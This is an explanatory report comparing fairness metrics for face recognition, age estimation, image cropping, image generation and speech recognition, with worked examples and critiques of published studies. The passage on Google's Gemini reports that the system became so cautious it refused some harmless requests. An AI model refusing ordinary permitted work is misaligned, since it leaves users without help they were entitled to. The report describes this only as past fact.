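Adding groups can dilute a Gini coefficient as well. Suppose one group has an error rate of 4% and every other group has a rate of 1%:

| Number of groups | Gini coefficient | Highest rate / lowest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 4 |
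| 5 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 4 |

Averaging over eight groups instead of two can dilute the worst-served group's effect on the score, even though that group is no better off. Scores based on the highest and lowest rates avoid this dilution, but they ignore the groups in between, and with more groups, chance alone is more likely to produce an extreme rate.

A working group on ISO/IEC biometric standards faced this choice when looking for ways to compare the quality of face photographs across groups. Busch, Doersch and colleagues (2024), in *Report of the Ad Hoc Group on Demographic Variability of Face Image*, give an invented example in which three groups have average quality scores of 72, 84 and 90. A fairness score based on the Gini coefficient is 0.93 for this example, where 1 is perfectly fair. Another score, which averages the largest gap between any two groups in the share of photographs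 rejected at each possible quality threshold, is 0.30. A regulator with a pass mark of 0.8 would approve the system on the first score and reject it on the second.

### Accuracy and fairness together

Buyers should not choose a system on its fairness score alone, because a system that declares every pair of photographs a non-match has equal error rates for everyone. Howard and colleagues therefore plotted each algorithm's GARBE score against its overall FNMR, then discarded every algorithm that was both less fair and less accurate than another. The remaining algorithms form a Pareto frontier, on which a buyer can gain fairness only by giving up accuracy, or the reverse.

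Nine of the 126 algorithms were on the frontier. The most accurate, from DiDi, had an overall FNMR of about 0.22% and a GARBE of 0.54. Another, from Intellifusion, had an FNMR of 0.38% and a GARBE of 0.37. Choosing Intellifusion's algorithm over DiDi's would lower the GARBE by 0.17 but add about 16 false non-matches per 10,000 same-person comparisons. The added errors are easy to explain to the public, but it is much harder to explain what the lower GARBE would mean for anyone, because the score combines two kinds of error across eight groups.

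The frontier narrows the list of algorithms while keeping the trade-off between them visible, which is a good use for a summary score. But the shortlist depends on how the frontier was drawn. The vertical axis was GARBE with one weight, the horizontal axis left out the overall FMR, and NIST's data gave each algorithm's rates at only one threshold. Changing any of these could put a different algorithm on the frontier. An algorithm could also gain or lose its place by chance if its rates were close to another's.

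### Comparing the metrics themselves

Fime's *When fairness metrics disagree operational implications for face recognition systems* compares 19 fairness metrics under varied real-world conditions. Fime concludes that different metrics can lead to different verdicts and that the right one depends on the type of bias a tester is looking for. Fime worked with academic partners on the research, which Sanon (2026), in *Certifying fairness in face recognition*, describes as showing that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias.

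Fime's *Biometrics testing services* advertises evaluation and certification of biometric products, so Fime has a commercial interest in the subject: buyers have more reason to pay a specialist if choosing a metric is difficult. The conclusion is still credible, because Systems A and B are enough to show that reasonable formulas can give conflicting results. They don't show how often this happens with real products, which matters more to a buyer.

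*When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, a 2026 paper by Khalid Alsayed, tries to measure the disagreement with a Fairness Disagreement Index. The index rescales several measures, such as accuracy, false positive rate and false negative rate, so that the groups' results on each run from 0 to 1. For every pair of measures, it then averages two quantities: how far apart the rescaled results are, and how differently the two measures rank the groups. An index of 0 means perfect agreement. The paper reports values from 1.10 to 1.14 for one face recognition model and from 0.99 to 1.05 for another, which Alsayed interprets as substantial disagreement.

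This is poor evidence about demographic fairness. The photographs had no demographic labels, so Alsayed grouped people by the first letter of their names, with A to F in one group, G to L in the next, and so on. Alsayed acknowledges this and presents the groups as stand-ins for studying how metrics behave.

The results don't show much disagreement between metrics either:

| Group | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
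|---|---|---|---|
| A (names from A to F) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| B (G to L) | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| C (M to R) | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| D (S to Z) | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

All three measures rank the groups in the same order, from A as the best served to D as the worst. They appear to conflict only if someone overlooks that higher values are better for accuracy but worse for error rates. The paper describes no step that makes higher values mean the same thing for all three measures. Applying its formula to the unchanged table gives an index of about 0.91, while reversing the accuracy column first gives 0.02. The published values come from other thresholds, so this doesn't prove that the same mistake produced them, but that mistake would explain why they are so high and why the ranking part of the index never changed with the threshold.

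The table's accuracy figures are also inconsistent with its error rates. If a system wrongly accepts 5% of different-person pairs and wrongly rejects 3% of same-person pairs, its accuracy must be between 95% and 97%, whatever the mix of pairs. Group A has these error rates, but the table lists its accuracy as 90%. The other three rows have the same problem.

Even a corrected index would not show a buyer which of two systems is fairer, because it compares how measures rank the groups within one system. FDR, IR and GARBE can all rank the same group as worst served and still differ on which system is fairer.

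### For and against a single score

The strongest reason to use a single score is that people have to make a single decision. A border agency choosing one system has to weigh false matches against false non-matches, whether or not it writes down how. A formula with a stated weight makes that judgement visible and lets others recalculate the score with a weight they prefer. A single score also helps in screening many algorithms, as the frontier shows, or in tracking one product across versions.

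The case against relying on a single score is that it omits what people most need to know, namely which group fares worst, which error that group faces, and how often the error happens. A score of 0.41 could belong to a system that mostly fails older women or one that mostly fails young men, and a court or regulator might treat those disparities differently.

Using a pass mark adds another difficulty because the scale of a score is partly arbitrary. Busch and colleagues suggest cubing their Gini-based score to make biased cases stand out, which turns 0.73 into 0.38 in one of their examples. Cubing never changes how systems rank, but it could easily change which ones pass a fixed mark.

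Howard and colleagues suggest that "fairness" may be the wrong name for metrics that only describe differences in performance, because people might consider some uses of face recognition unfair however well the system performs. They point out that fairness is primarily a matter of social perception, and that researchers know little about how mathematical scores relate to what people perceive as fair.

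A summary score is most useful when reported with its formula, its weight and the group error rates. Without those rates, a reader can't tell whether a good score means the disparities are small or the formula gives them little weight.

### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

The seller of System A could truthfully advertise a fairness score of 0.9996 out of 1, while the seller of System B could truthfully claim that its product is fairer than System A on two of the three leading metrics. Most sellers could find some combination that favours their product, because they can choose among 19 metrics, several plausible weights, and different groupings and thresholds.

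This doesn't require dishonesty. A tester who calculates several scores and finds one of them alarming may look for reasons to doubt that score, and would never have looked if the result had been reassuring. The usual protection is to choose the metric before the test. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), whose Part 10 deals with demographic groups, now requires this. Before testing begins, the tester must write a plan that names:

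- the demographic variables and groups
- the error rates or other performance measures
- the measure or measures of the differences between groups
- the size of difference that the test is looking for
- the number of people needed, and the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of missing a real difference.

The standard also has rules for reporting the people tested, the intended use and the policy for setting the threshold. In its example, two groups have false non-match rates (FNMRs) of 10% and 20%, and the disparity is described both as ten percentage points and as a factor of two. For more than two groups, its measures include the highest rate relative to the geometric mean, and the Gini coefficient. These rules and measures give testers common terms and make it harder to hide an inconvenient choice.

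The standard doesn't specify which score to use. Formulas that combine several disparities into one number, which the standard calls aggregate equitability measures, appear only in an annex included for information, so a test can comply without using any of them. The standard also sets no acceptable level of disparity, leaving regulators and buyers to set their own, and gives no guidance on finding the causes of disparities.

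Even with a plan, the tester can still name several measures in advance and then put the most flattering one in the press release. Outsiders also need a way to check that the plan was written before the test, such as a dated copy held by someone independent.

Two of GARBE's designers, Yevgeniy Sirotin and John Howard, edited the standard, according to Biometric Update's *Publication of ISO standard sets up biometric bias tests and measurement*. That may have helped get the Gini coefficient, which GARBE uses, included, but the standard lists it alongside other methods and does not recommend it above them. The list may change, because ISO/IEC marked the standard for revision in January 2025, less than four months after publishing it.

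## Measuring fairness in other image systems

Testers can check face matching against correct answers. Other image systems tag photographs, detect pedestrians, estimate ages, crop pictures or generate images of invented people. Testers have to decide what counts as an error in each of these tasks, and cropping and image generation often have no correct answer.

### Finding and describing people

Many tests of image systems compare recall, also called the true positive rate, across groups. If a system tags 80 of 100 nurses who look like women as "nurse", but only 67 of 100 who look like men, the recall gap is 13 percentage points. A system with no gap meets the equal opportunity criterion.

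*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) presents a Meta benchmark for measuring such gaps, with about 32,000 photographs showing 50,000 people. Trained annotators in six countries drew a box around each person, chose one or two of 52 descriptions, such as "nurse" or "skateboarder", and recorded attributes including hair type and lighting. For skin tone, three annotators each picked at least two neighbouring tones on the Monk scale, and the dataset keeps all their choices. Unlike the people in Casual Conversations and Sony's newer FHIBE dataset, those in FACET were not asked about their age or gender, so these labels describe only how they look.

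Gustafson and colleagues first tested CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with descriptions. It recognized dancers more often if they looked like women (by 21.7 points) and gardeners more often if they looked like men (by 16.4 points). Some gaps followed stereotypes, such as the 12.9-point gap in favour of nurses who looked like women. Smaller gaps may be due to chance. FACET has about 10,000 people who look like women, or fewer than 200 per description on average, and with so few people, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight points.

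Recall also doesn't account for wrong tags. A system that tagged every woman in a hospital as a nurse would have perfect recall for female nurses, even though it mislabelled all the female doctors.

For systems that locate people, the gap depends on how accurately the system must draw the box. Testers divide the area where the system's box and the annotator's box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover. Gustafson and colleagues report these results for a common detector, Faster R-CNN:

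| Overlap needed to count as found | Recall, lightest skin tone | Recall, darkest skin tone | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.4% | 96.5% | 1.9 |
| 75% | 85.0% | 80.4% | 4.6 |

Among people with dreadlocks, the detector found those with the three darkest skin tones slightly more often than those with the three lightest at the 50% setting. At 75%, it found the darker-skinned group 9.1 percentage points less often. The looser setting may be enough for a car that only has to detect a pedestrian, but a system that tracks a person's exact position needs the stricter one.

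Averaging over descriptions can hide large gaps. Another detector, Detic, scored 45.4% on young backpackers and 29.8% on older ones, but 22.8% on young trumpeters and 38.4% on older ones. The average over the two descriptions is 34.1% for both age groups.

### Meta's three indicators

*Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues, 2022) explains the three tests that Meta AI released while acknowledging that no definition of fairness is universal. The tests apply to feature extractors, the parts of image models that turn a picture into numbers. Developers reuse these parts in many products.

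- *Harmful mislabelling* is the share of people in each group for whom the model's five most likely labels include a harmful one, such as "ape" or "prison", with at least a set level of confidence.
- *Geographic disparity* is the difference in how often the model recognizes household objects in homes from different regions and income levels.
- *Similarity search* takes a photograph of a face, finds the most similar faces in a database, and measures how many have the same gender as the person in the photograph.

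The best model on the second and third tests was trained on a billion random, unlabelled Instagram photographs. In the similarity search, about 95% of its results had the right gender for men and lighter-skinned women, compared with about 85% for darker-skinned women. But on one of the two datasets for harmful mislabelling, the models trained on Instagram were among the worst. A model trained in a similar way on ImageNet, a much smaller and more carefully selected collection, did best.

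The three rankings need not agree. A model that has little confidence in any label can avoid harmful labels without being any better at recognizing a stove in a poor household. Goyal and colleagues report results at several confidence thresholds because a stricter threshold removes useful labels along with harmful ones.

The geographic test also mixes the effects of location and income. The models recognized objects about 20 points less often in African homes than in European ones, and about 25 points less often in the poorest homes than in the richest. But 37 of the 63 African households were in the lowest income group, and none of the 34 European households were, so some of the gap between continents is probably due to income.

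Harmful mislabelling can also hurt some groups more than others even when it happens to them at equal rates. In 2015, Google Photos tagged Black people as gorillas, which repeated a racist insult in a way that the same absurd mistake about a white person would not.

### Estimating age

Shops and websites increasingly use software to estimate customers' ages from their faces. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which the estimates are too high or too low. This average is a poor guide to how well the software enforces a legal age limit.

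Because age estimates are imprecise, a business with an age limit of 18 commonly sets a "challenge age" of 25. Anyone who appears younger than 25 must prove their age in another way. A false positive lets a child through, while a false negative makes an adult show a document. Suppose ten 17-year-olds try two systems. The first estimates that all of them are 20, so its mean error is three years, but it lets nobody through. The second is exactly right about nine of them but estimates that the tenth is 27. Its mean error is only one year, but it lets one child through.

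*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports NIST's tests of such systems. The figures below come from an August 2025 update and are based on photographs from immigration offices. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the false positive rates for boys are across six regions of birth.

| Algorithm | Mean error, ages 18 to 24 | 17-year-olds who pass as 25 | Gini coefficient, 17-year-old boys |
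|---|---|---|---|
| Innovatrics 001 | 2.3 years | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| Idemia 002 | 2.6 years | 1.9% | 0.75 |
| Dermalog 002 | 3.6 years | 15.2% | 0.14 |
| AIlu 001 | 5.9 years | 52.2% | 0.15 |

Innovatrics had the lowest mean error of the four, but let through two and a half times as many 17-year-olds as Idemia. AIlu's algorithm let through at least 34% of boys from every region, and Idemia's let through no more than about 3% from any, yet the Gini coefficient makes AIlu's look much fairer. A coefficient for boys alone also leaves out differences between the sexes. Dermalog had the lowest coefficient of the four, but let through 31% of East European girls and only 6% of East European boys.

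An update can also change which group fares worst. One algorithm from Neurotechnology let through 84% of 17-year-old West African boys. The company's next version reduced this to 10%, but the rate for East Asian boys stayed at about 37%.

Raising the challenge age protects more children but wrongly challenges more adults. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, gives the example of an algorithm whose false positive rate fell from 2.9% to 0.3% when the challenge age rose from 25 to 31, while the share of adults it wrongly challenged rose from 8.2% to 19.9%. Those adults can still get in if they have a document, so the change most affects people who don't.

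The best algorithm in NIST's 2026 age estimation results depends on the use, because the rankings change with the ages and demographic groups of the people tested, the image resolution and the challenge age (Singal, 2026, *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*). In January, Yoti had the lowest mean error in a comparison by image resolution, while Regula led in the comparison by region (Biometric Update, *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*). In May, Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate at a challenge age of 25 (Biometric Update, *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*).

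The 2025 figures show that the better algorithm can depend on the mix of ages. An algorithm from the company ROC let through 0.4% of 14-year-olds, compared with 1.3% for one from the Czech Technical University. But ROC's let through more 17-year-olds, 6.8% compared with 5.1%. A website that mostly attracts younger teenagers could reasonably choose a different algorithm than an off-licence would.

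### Twitter's cropping tool

Twitter used to crop large photographs automatically for its previews, around the point where a model estimated people would look first. In September 2020, users posted examples in which the tool seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. Others complained that it cropped photographs of women to show their bodies instead of their heads.

Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, three Twitter researchers, tested the company's cropping model in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They joined photographs of two celebrities side by side and recorded which person the model chose. They repeated this 10,000 times for each pairing of four groups: Black women, Black men, white women and white men. Their criterion was demographic parity, which meant the model should choose each group in a pairing about half the time.

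The model favoured women over men and, to a lesser extent, white people over Black people. It chose white women over Black men 63.5% of the time. Black men's selection rate was therefore 57% of white women's, well below the 80% that the rule from US labour law would require. The paper gives a one-point margin of error, but this applies only to the photographs in the dataset. The dataset had just 213 photographs of white women, and drawing the same ones repeatedly doesn't add new people.

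The racial disparity also depended on how the researchers presented the photographs. When the model scored each photograph separately, it favored Black men over white men, and it favored white women over Black women by a smaller margin. Yee and colleagues speculate that the model responds to contrast, since light skin stands out against the dark backgrounds in many of the photographs.

A tiny difference in scores could have a large effect because the tool always chose the highest-scoring point. If two people in a popular photograph scored almost the same, every user who posted it would get a preview of the same person. Choosing points at random in proportion to their scores would spread attention more evenly but make the crops unpredictable.

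The complaint about women's bodies pointed to a harm that the metrics didn't measure. In a sample of 100 photographs of each sex, the tool missed the head in no more than three photographs of women and three of men, usually because it had picked out something like a number on a sports shirt. By this measure, it treated women and men about equally. But a viewer who sees a preview of a woman's body doesn't know that a shirt number caused it, and the image still fits a long history of treating women as sexual objects.

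Yee and colleagues call this *representational harm*, meaning harm from a depiction that reinforces the subordination of a group. Examples include stereotypes, insults and leaving people out. Metrics can miss this harm because it depends on context. Demographic parity treats being chosen as a benefit, which makes sense if the photograph shows two software engineers, but not if it shows two people accused of a crime.

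The researchers concluded that even a tool that achieved parity would have no good basis for deciding how to present people, and that users should have more control. They considered offering users several crops, letting them pick the central point, or not cropping at all. Twitter had already promised to rely less on the tool, and in May 2021 it began showing most photographs uncropped, saying that people were best placed to decide how to crop an image.

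This conclusion is persuasive for cropping, where the alternative has few drawbacks. User control doesn't protect everyone, though, because the person who posts a photograph may not be the person in it. The conclusion is also harder to apply to age checks or pedestrian detection, where the people affected cannot choose the result.

### Generated images

A request to an image generator for "a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's sex, race or age. A tester can count how often each group appears in the images, but needs a reference point to decide whether the shares are fair.

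Suppose that 51% of a country's people and 40% of its doctors are women. A system produces 100 images of a doctor, 40 showing women and 60 showing men:

| Reference point | Images that should show women | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50 | 10 too few |
| The country's population | 51 | 11 too few |
| The country's doctors | 40 | Exact match |

If the system had drawn 50 women, it would have passed the first test and failed the third. If the user had asked for "a female doctor", all 100 images should have shown women, so the 60 images of men would be mistakes.

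There are reasonable arguments for each reference point. Equal shares avoid suggesting that medicine is a man's job, but they are harder to define for race, because the result depends on how many racial groups the tester counts. Population shares avoid that problem, but a service with users worldwide has to decide which country's population to use. Workforce shares describe the profession accurately, including any effects of past discrimination. Following the user's request respects their choice, but it doesn't help when the request doesn't specify gender or race.

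With 100 images, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so 40 women would be only weak evidence that the system's long-run share of women is below 50%. A system that always drew the most common kind of doctor would show a man every time, even if it had learned the workforce shares perfectly. Twitter's tool had the same problem because it always chose the highest score.

Counting people can also miss how the images portray them. A set with 50 women and 50 men would pass the test of equal shares, but it would still repeat a stereotype if it showed every man as a surgeon and every woman as a smiling assistant in a white coat.

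In February 2024, users who asked Google's Gemini chatbot for images of German soldiers from 1943 or America's founding fathers received images of people of several races. These images might have satisfied a test of equal shares, but they were historically wrong and not what the users had asked for. Within days, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without allowing for requests where that made no sense, and that the system had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature that August.

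More recent measurements still find stereotypes when the prompt leaves gender open. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, gave five models more than 3,000 prompts about everyday activities, objects and places, and analysed about 2.3 million of the images they produced. Women appeared mostly in scenes of caring and contact with other people, and men in scenes of technical or physical work. Software judged the gender of the people in the images, so the results describe only how those people looked. Everyday activities have no workforce to compare the images with. A tester who didn't want to use equal shares of women and men as the standard would have to find out how often each group does each activity, then decide whether the images should match.

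## Comparing speech systems across speakers

### Five commercial systems in 2020

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested products from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They cut the interviews into clips of 5 to 50 seconds and selected 2,141 clips from each group, so that the speakers' ages and sexes and the clips' lengths were similar. The systems made nearly twice as many errors for Black speakers:

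| Word error rate (WER) | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five systems | 35% | 19% |
| Microsoft (most accurate) | 27% | 15% |
| Apple (least accurate) | 45% | 23% |
| Men, average of the five systems | 41% | 21% |
| Women, average of the five systems | 30% | 17% |

The disparity looks much larger when the same results are summarized as the share of unusable transcripts. If a WER above 50% makes a transcript unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' clips had unusable transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips, a ratio of about 14 to one.

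To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 matched phrases, such as "and my mother was a", that Black and white speakers of the same sex and similar age had said in identical words. The error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high, so differences in pronunciation and rhythm must have contributed. The comparison could not show whether grammar also contributed, because it left out phrases that only one group used. For example, some speakers of African American Vernacular English say "he a pastor", and a language model the researchers tested was much worse at predicting this than "he's a pastor".

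Where and how the interviews took place may also have affected the results. All the white speakers lived in California, while the Black speakers lived in North Carolina, Washington, DC, and New York State. The highest error rates came from Princeville, North Carolina, where the interviewers recorded on cassette tapes in 2004. Princeville's speakers also used the most features of the dialect, so it's hard to tell how much the tapes contributed. In Rochester, New York, where Black speakers used the fewest of these features, the median WER was 20%, close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento.

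These products are now out of date, but newer systems show a similar pattern. Many recent tests use Fair-Speech, a Meta dataset that Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (which shares its main title with the 2021 paper on Casual Conversations). It contains about 26,500 voice commands from 593 people in the United States, who reported their own age, gender, ethnicity, income band and first language. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) ran nine systems on these recordings in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, and Black speakers had the highest WER of any ethnic group on all nine.

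### Gaps, ratios and weighted scores

Suppose a company replaces its speech system with a better one:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| WER, group A | 20% | 4% |
| WER, group B | 36% | 9% |
| Absolute gap | 16 points | 5 points |
| Ratio | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| Worst-group WER | 36% | 9% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Both groups benefit, and group B now has five more errors per 100 words than group A, down from 16. But the ratio of their error rates and the Gini coefficient get worse, because group A's error rate fell by 80% and group B's by only 75%. The ratio would improve if the company counted correct words instead of errors. If neither system inserts extra words, the old one gets 80 words in 100 right for group A and 64 for group B, a ratio of 1.25, and the new one gets 96 and 91 right, a ratio of 1.05.

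The same conflict appears in the results that Ginjala and colleagues report for Fair-Speech. The Gini coefficients below follow from their published rates for seven ethnic groups:

| System | Lowest group WER | WER for Black speakers | Gap (points) | Ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 5.3% | 12.1% | 6.8 | 2.3 | 0.18 |
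| Whisper-large-v3 | 3.3% | 10.2% | 6.9 | 3.1 | 0.25 |
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 | 0.09 |

Wav2Vec2 is the fairest of the four systems by ratio and Gini coefficient, but it gets at least a quarter of words wrong for every group. A Black speaker choosing among these systems would do best with Qwen3, which has the smallest gap and the lowest worst-group WER. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting each group's WER alongside any relative measure. This is sensible because readers can calculate the other summaries from the group rates.

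Some researchers combine accuracy and disparity in a weighted score. Bhattacharjee, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech*, introduced one to compare typical speech with the speech of children born with a cleft lip or palate:

fairness score = −α × (average of the two groups' error rates) − β × (gap between them)

Scores closer to zero are better. If α and β are both 0.5, which fits the published results, the new system in the first example scores −5.75 and the old one −22. But if the company then made the new system worse for group A, raising that group's WER from 4% to 8% while group B's stayed at 9%, the score would improve to −4.75, even though nobody was better off. This happens whenever β is more than half of α, because narrowing the gap then raises the score by more than the better-served group's extra errors lower it.

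A group's average score can also hide large differences within the group. Bhattacharjee, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Anchored First-Order Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning based Whisper Fine-Tuning*, adapted Whisper to cleft speech. On recordings in Kannada, an Indian language, their best version had a WER of 2.5% for typical speech and an average of 30.4% for cleft speech. That average combines 19.7% for children with mild speech problems, 14.1% for those with moderate problems and 57.5% for those with severe ones.

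### Averaging over words or speakers

A group's word error rate (WER) depends on how the tester averages it. Suppose a system makes 45 errors on one speaker's 900 words (5%) and 40 errors on another's 100 words (40%). Pooling the two recordings gives 85 errors in 1,000 words, or 8.5%. Averaging the two speakers' rates gives 22.5%.

The pooled rate measures how often the system gets a word wrong. The speaker average counts each person equally, however little they say, so it measures how well the system serves people. The choice between them can change which group looks worse served. If another group had two speakers with a WER of 10% each, its pooled rate and speaker average would both be 10%, which is worse than the first group's pooled rate (8.5%) but better than its speaker average (22.5%).

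Testers can also average the WERs of individual recordings, which gives short utterances more influence. *Decoding disparities*, a study of Black and white patients talking to nurses at home, found that Amazon's general-purpose system had an average WER of 59% but a median of 39%. Its WER was 86% for utterances of fewer than five words and 37% for those of more than eleven. Some of the errors occurred because the system attributed correctly transcribed words to the wrong speaker.

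Even the same model can show very different disparities on the same dataset. For Whisper-small on Fair-Speech, Veliche and colleagues report word error rates of 17.0% for Black speakers and 4.5% for white speakers, a ratio of 3.8. Ginjala and colleagues report 18.6% and 10.5%, a ratio of 1.8. The two teams may have run the model with different settings or standardized the transcripts differently. Whisper also sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, and a few such transcripts can add hundreds of errors and raise a pooled error rate.

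### A regression model of errors

Comparing group WERs directly has two statistical weaknesses. It treats every recording as independent evidence, although one person's results tend to be alike, as they are with repeated attempts at face matching. The groups may also differ in other ways, such as age or background noise. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, address both with mixed-effects Poisson regression. This treats the number of errors in a recording as a random count (a Poisson variable) with an expected value λ, where

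log λ = log *N* + μ + *r* + θ*x*

Each term on the right accounts for one influence on the errors:

- *N* is the number of words spoken, so a recording twice as long should have twice as many errors.
- μ is the effect of the speaker's group, which the tester wants to measure.
- *r* is the speaker effect. It is positive for people whom the system finds unusually hard to transcribe and negative for those it finds easy, and the model assumes that it follows a bell curve centred on zero.
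- *x* is a covariate, such as age or noise, and θ is the size of its effect. A model can include several covariates.

The disparity ratio between groups A and B is e^(μ_B − μ_A). Suppose μ is log 0.05 for group A and log 0.10 for group B. In a recording of 20 words, the expected number of errors under the model is one for a typical speaker in group A and two for a typical speaker in group B, so the disparity ratio is 2. For a speaker in group A with a speaker effect of 0.4, the expected number is about 1.5, because e^0.4 is about 1.5.

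Liu and colleagues tested the regression on simulated data with no real disparity. When each group had 100 speakers who varied widely, the usual comparison of WERs wrongly found a significant disparity in 42.6% of trials. The regression did so in 5.2%, close to the 5% expected from a correct test. In another simulation, a nuisance factor that raised errors by 11% affected 90% of one group's recordings and 10% of the other's. The usual comparison wrongly found a significant disparity in 83.3% of these trials, compared with 5.1% for the regression.

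They also compared men and women in two test sets from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings. The usual method found that men had significantly fewer errors in one set and significantly more in the other. The regression found no significant difference in either, because the sets had only 40 and 33 speakers.

The regression can also show a larger disparity than the pooled WERs do. On Fair-Speech, one of Meta's systems had WERs of 4.9% for Black speakers, 5.1% for Hispanic speakers and 4.0% for white speakers. Veliche and colleagues fitted the model and estimated that Black speakers had about twice the error rate of white speakers and nearly twice that of Hispanic speakers. They included no covariates, so adjusting for age or gender can't explain the difference. A few white and Hispanic speakers with very high error rates may explain it, because they would raise their groups' pooled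 WERs more than the estimate for a typical speaker.

Liu (2026) refined the method in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*. Liu kept the Poisson model for insertions, because a system can insert any number of words, but used a binomial model for deletions and substitutions, because their total can't exceed the number of words the speaker said. Liu also added a numerical summary of each sentence's meaning as a covariate, in case one group happened to read harder sentences.

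On the first LibriSpeech test set, men's word error rate with Qwen2-Audio was 28% lower than women's. Adjusting for speaker effects reduced the estimated difference to 22%, and also adjusting for sentence meaning reduced it to about 20%, which was not statistically significant. Liu attributes the original disparity largely to individual speakers and sentences rather than gender. The evidence for this is weak because the final estimate's confidence interval extends from 38% fewer errors for men to 4% more. The test had too few speakers to rule out a substantial disparity. Whether a tester should adjust for a covariate at all is also a question about fairness.

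### ASR-FAIRBENCH

Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues (2025), in *ASR-FAIRBENCH*, use a regression of this kind to rank systems on a public leaderboard. They test each system on a tenth of Fair-Speech and calculate its score in six steps:

1. Use the regression to predict the WER of each group.
2. Give the best-served group 100 points and the worst-served group 0, and place the others between them in proportion to their WERs.
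3. Average the points, weighting each group by its share of the data.
4. If the differences between groups are statistically significant, with a p-value (*p*) below 0.05, multiply the average by *p* / 0.05.
5. Average the results for gender, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic background to get an overall fairness score.
6. Calculate the Fairness-Adjusted ASR Score (FAAS), which is 10 × log₁₀(fairness score / WER).

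With only two groups, the size of the gap between them does not affect the second and third steps. Women recorded 54% of the commands in Fair-Speech, so a system gets 54 points for gender whether it makes slightly more errors for men or five times as many. Native English speakers recorded 81% of the commands, so a system gets 81 points for first language if it is more accurate for them and 19 if it is more accurate for everyone else.

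The fourth step reduces the score for a clear disparity. A *p*-value of 0.01 would reduce 54 points to about 11, and a *p*-value of 0.0001 would reduce them to about 0.1. But testing the same system on more people would also tend to lower both the *p*-value and the score, even if the disparity stayed the same.

The final ranking mostly reflects accuracy. Halving the WER adds three points to the FAAS, as does doubling the fairness score. Among the five systems that Rai and colleagues list, WERs differ by a factor of eight, which changes the FAAS by nine points. Fairness scores differ by a factor of only 1.5, which changes it by less than two points. Whisper-medium came first with a WER of 6%, although Whisper-tiny, with a WER of 24%, had a better fairness score. Fairness changed the order of only two systems, which had similar WERs of 40% and 43%.

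### Systems with language-model decoders

In many new speech systems, an audio encoder processes the sound and passes the result to a large language model, which writes the transcript. Because language models learn largely from standard written English, they might replace what a speaker said with more conventional wording, and do so more often for speakers of other dialects. Ginjala and colleagues tested this by comparing five such systems with Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, and three versions of OpenAI's Whisper, which learned to predict text only from transcripts of speech.

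The researchers found no general increase in racial disparities. On Fair-Speech, the ratio between the worst-served and best-served ethnic groups was 2.3 to 3.7 for the five newer systems and 3.1 to 4.0 for Whisper. The researchers acknowledge that the systems also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the language model. Participants in Fair-Speech answered broad prompts in their own words, although the paper says they all read the same sentences, so some of the disparity could come from what they chose to say.

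Whisper's results for accent were less reassuring. On Common Voice, a collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, the largest version had a WER of 19.0% for speakers with Indian accents, compared with 13.2% for the medium version. Inserted words accounted for half of its errors. In one case, "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens". The larger version therefore had a worse accent ratio than the medium one (5.3 compared with 3.2), even though its ethnicity ratio was slightly better (3.1 compared with 3.3).

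### What WER leaves out

Word error rate (WER) doesn't measure how misleading an error is. A reader might not notice that "go and see what happens" is a transcription error, because it is an ordinary phrase. If a doctor says "the patient has no pain", omitting "the" and omitting "no" both give a WER of 20%, but only omitting "no" changes the diagnosis.

Sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) can matter as much as words. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of medical uses, cites tests in which Google and Amazon systems got such sounds wrong more than 90% of the time. Koenecke and colleagues removed "mhm" and "uh" before scoring because the five systems they compared handled them differently. This made the comparison more consistent but excluded any errors on a patient's yes or no.

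The reference transcript also reflects a decision about how speech ought to look in writing. Koenecke and colleagues changed "aks" to "ask" in their transcripts because none of the systems used the first spelling. Suppose someone who stutters says "I I want to go", and one system writes every word while another removes the repetition:

| Reference transcript | WER if the system writes "I I want to go" | WER if it writes "I want to go" |
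|---|---|---|
| "I I want to go" | 0% | 20% |
| "I want to go" | 25% | 0% |

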